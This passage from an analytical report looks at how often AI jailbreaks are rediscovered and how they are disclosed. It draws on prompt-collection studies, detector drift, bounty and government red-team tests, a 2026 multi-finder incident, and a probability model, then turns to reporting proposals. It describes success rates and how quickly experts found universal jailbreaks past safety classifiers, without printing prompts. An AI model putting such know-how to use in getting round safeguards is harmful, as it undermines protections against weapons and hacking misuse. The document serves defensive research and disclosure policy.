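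The prompts also worked on other models. About 90% of the jailbreaks on one large website were for GPT-3.5, yet the most effective prompt Shen and colleagues tested succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% on ChatGLM, a Chinese model. Obscure prompts could work as well as popular ones. Of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller groups, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. A tester who searches the forums and finds nothing similar therefore can't conclude that attackers don't have the jailbreak.

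Piet and colleagues combined part of Shen's collection with prompts from a site called JailbreakChat to measure how fast circulating jailbreaks changed. They trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a stricter setting. Most new prompts must have resembled older ones, so a jailbreak found privately in late 2023 would probably often have been similar to one already circulating.

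The data probably exaggerates that resemblance, though. For each day, Piet and colleagues sampled prompts from JailbreakChat in proportion to their votes, but Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. The later months therefore contain many old prompts. The dataset also leaves out multi-message attacks and attacks generated by a program.

### Bounties and expert testing since 2025

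Some companies surround their models with classifiers, smaller models that check what goes in and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a system at Anthropic, which invited 405 people to a bounty programme with prizes of up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, and the test used ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the installation let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

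Nobody won this bounty, so there were no winning methods to compare, and we can't use it to estimate how often two people find the same universal jailbreak. But the result does limit how easy the search could have been. If participants had found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 4,720 hours would have been under 1%. The average search probably takes 1,600 hours or more. This estimate applies only to the prototype tested, which refused far more requests than later versions, so it was probably harder to get past.

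The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had far more success, finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. It compared two systems released six months apart. One of its experts got past the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse.

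Attackers could have had the first system's jailbreak before AISI started. The second system's jailbreak was new, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its experts took. Someone with comparable skill could still find it in a working day.

Tests of later models gave similar times. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to OpenAI documentation cited by the security company Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

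OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. If much of that search came before AISI's tests, the automated search and the human experts were finding different jailbreaks. Attackers with similar computing power would then be less likely to find what a human expert found, but defenders could also rely less on automated search to find the remaining jailbreaks.

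It is hard to reconcile 4,720 hours without success with success in six or seven hours. The systems and the tests for success differed. AISI's staff are specialists, and companies give them access that attackers lack. Burges Salmon, a law firm, writes that for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent this included versions of the models built to be helpful without refusing, and the safety monitor's written reasoning. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in those systems. An attacker without that access would be slower, but it is unclear by how much.

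Protection also varies a lot between models. In recent tests, AISI got past some systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. A privately found jailbreak for one of the weak systems is probably already circulating in some form. AISI also found that safeguards don't automatically improve as models do. Models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks worked, using attacks from a public competition AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan.

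### Several finders within days

In June 2026 several groups got past the same safeguards at nearly the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong filters against requests for help with hacking. Within days, American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July.

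If the companies all used the same method, it was easy enough to find that attackers had probably found it too, so blocking it closed off something they were likely to use. If each company had its own method, attackers were less likely to have any particular one, but there would have been many ways in, and blocking one would have achieved little. Counting how many people succeeded doesn't show which was the case.

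Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes only the method from Amazon's report. Anthropic says a new classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Software patches usually have no such side effect, and a company that blocked 50 jailbreaks one at a time might block more harmless requests with each fix.

Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor because weaker, publicly available models found the same software flaws. It also says nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. The company has an obvious interest in that view, though it says testers at the US Commerce Department agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

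### A worked estimate

Suppose a test team finds a jailbreak after 1,000 hours of searching, and attackers search the same model for 10,000 hours. If the attackers are as good at it as the team, they should make about ten finds. If only one jailbreak exists, all ten are the team's jailbreak, and the chance that the attackers missed it is tiny. If 50 equally findable jailbreaks exist, the ten finds are spread over all 50, and each jailbreak gets an average of 0.2. The chance that the attackers have found a given one is

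$$P = 1 - e^{-H/(TK)}$$

where $H$ is the attackers' hours, $T$ is the average number of hours per find and $K$ is the number of jailbreaks. With 50 jailbreaks this gives $1-e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%.

| Jailbreaks that exist | Chance attackers have the team's | Different jailbreaks attackers hold | Still working after the team's is fixed | Average hours for a new attacker to find one after the fix |
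|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1 | 0 | no limit |
| 5 | 86% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 1,110 |
| 50 | 18% | 9.1 | 8.9 | 1,020 |
| 500 | 2% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1,002 |

Neither the team's effort nor the attackers' effort changes from row to row, but the chance ranges from near certainty to 2%. The team can't tell from its 1,000 hours of work which row applies.

With 50 jailbreaks, fixing the one the team found reduces the attackers' collection from about 9.1 to 8.9 on average, and newcomers need only 20 more hours to find another. The low chance that attackers have this particular jailbreak isn't reassuring, because they almost certainly have a different one. When there are many jailbreaks, each is less likely to be rediscovered and fixing it helps less, as with software flaws that are dense rather than sparse.

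The differences between jailbreaks and software flaws change these numbers:

| Assumption | If one jailbreak exists | If 50 exist |
|---|---|---|
| As above | over 99.9% | 18% |
| The filter changes every quarter, so only 2,500 of the hours count | 92% | 5% |
| Attackers are ten times slower than the team | 63% | 2% |
| Attackers also spend 10,000 hours on each of three similar models, and jailbreaks carry over | over 99.9% | 55% |
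| Five of the 50 are easy and account for half of all finds | (does not apply) | 37% |

The last row is higher than 18% because the team probably found an easy jailbreak, which attackers are likely to find too. The chance also depends heavily on how similarly the two sides search. If half of the 50 jailbreaks can be found only by hand and the other half only by machine, a jailbreak that the team found by hand has a 33% chance of being known to attackers who also search by hand, and no chance of being known to attackers who use only machines.

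The 10,000 hours could come from 100 people who each spend 100. If they share what they find, each of them has about nine different jailbreaks. If they don't, each has about a 10% chance of having any jailbreak and a 0.2% chance of having the team's. An individual attacker is therefore much more likely to get a jailbreak from open sharing on forums than by rediscovering one.

None of these inputs is well known. One find in 1,000 hours is weak evidence, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 270 to 40,000 hours. With 50 jailbreaks, that uncertainty alone means the chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 52%. Nobody has measured the attackers' hours. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian criminals have used jailbreaks for hacking.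 Attackers clearly do search, but these reports don't measure how much.

AISI's figures give a much higher chance that attackers already know the jailbreak. At seven hours per find, attackers as skilled as AISI's experts would make about 1,400 finds in 10,000 hours. If there were 50 equally findable jailbreaks, they would almost certainly have found all of them. Attackers 100 times slower would have about a 25% chance of having found any given one.

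### How many alternatives exist

This estimate depends most on the number of jailbreaks, for which there is a little evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only simple, publicly available methods. This suggests the rows for 50 or more jailbreaks fit some current models, though perhaps not the best defended ones. AISI found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards and expects to find more like those in GPT-5.6, which also suggests that testers rarely run out of vulnerabilities to find.

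But many of those jailbreaks may be variants of a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If 50 jailbreaks belong to five equal families, and one fix stops a whole family, the row for five applies. Attackers then have an 86% chance of having a jailbreak from the same family as the team's, and the fix removes a fifth of the jailbreaks they could use. For its fixes to have much effect, a company should aim them at families. It should also expect attackers to know the family even if they don't know the exact jailbreak.

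A company could estimate the number of jailbreaks by capture–recapture, as Geer suggested for software flaws, counting two teams' finds as the same if one fix would stop both. Testers with similar training probably search in similar ways, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

Bounty programmes already collect some of the data needed for this estimate. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covered a later version of Anthropic's classifiers, participants received eight questions and reported how long each attempt took to develop. If the company also recorded which submissions a single fix would stop, it could estimate how many hours each find takes and how often participants find the same flaw.

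### Proposals for shared reporting

Duplicates can be recorded only if people have somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% gave no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of the most advanced models to offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. If a second person had reported the same jailbreak, probably no one would have counted it.

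Outsiders seldom learn the results of the programmes that do exist. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons require participants to sign agreements that stop them from publishing their finds, even after a fix. It is unclear whether those agreements let a finder warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, takes reports from anyone and requires no such agreement. Finders may tell other companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing.

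The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre compared jailbreaks with software flaws in *From bugs to bypasses* and argued for treating the two more alike. They thought bounties could help the way disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for running bounty programmes, based partly on the Gray Swan competition.

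Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four scores, discoverability, is a rough estimate of whether attackers could have the jailbreak. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the score distinguishes techniques that are already public from those that ordinary testing would find and those that need specialist work. The categories are sensible, but the score rates one jailbreak at a time. If a model has 50 jailbreaks that are all moderately hard to find, each could get a modest score while attackers almost certainly hold several. Experts would also be guessing how easily others will find a technique, and Ablon and Bogart found nothing in BUSBY's records that predicted which software flaws would last.

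Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports year-round, grade them by one standard, and tell every affected company at the same time, under a limited embargo. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks.

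Telling every company at once makes more sense for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because the same prompt may work on all of their models, and a fix at one company might lead attackers to try the others. But the risk of leaks grows with the number of recipients, as it did for Linux distributors. The clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. They don't list the number of duplicate reports, though a clearinghouse that received reports about every company's models would be well placed to count them.
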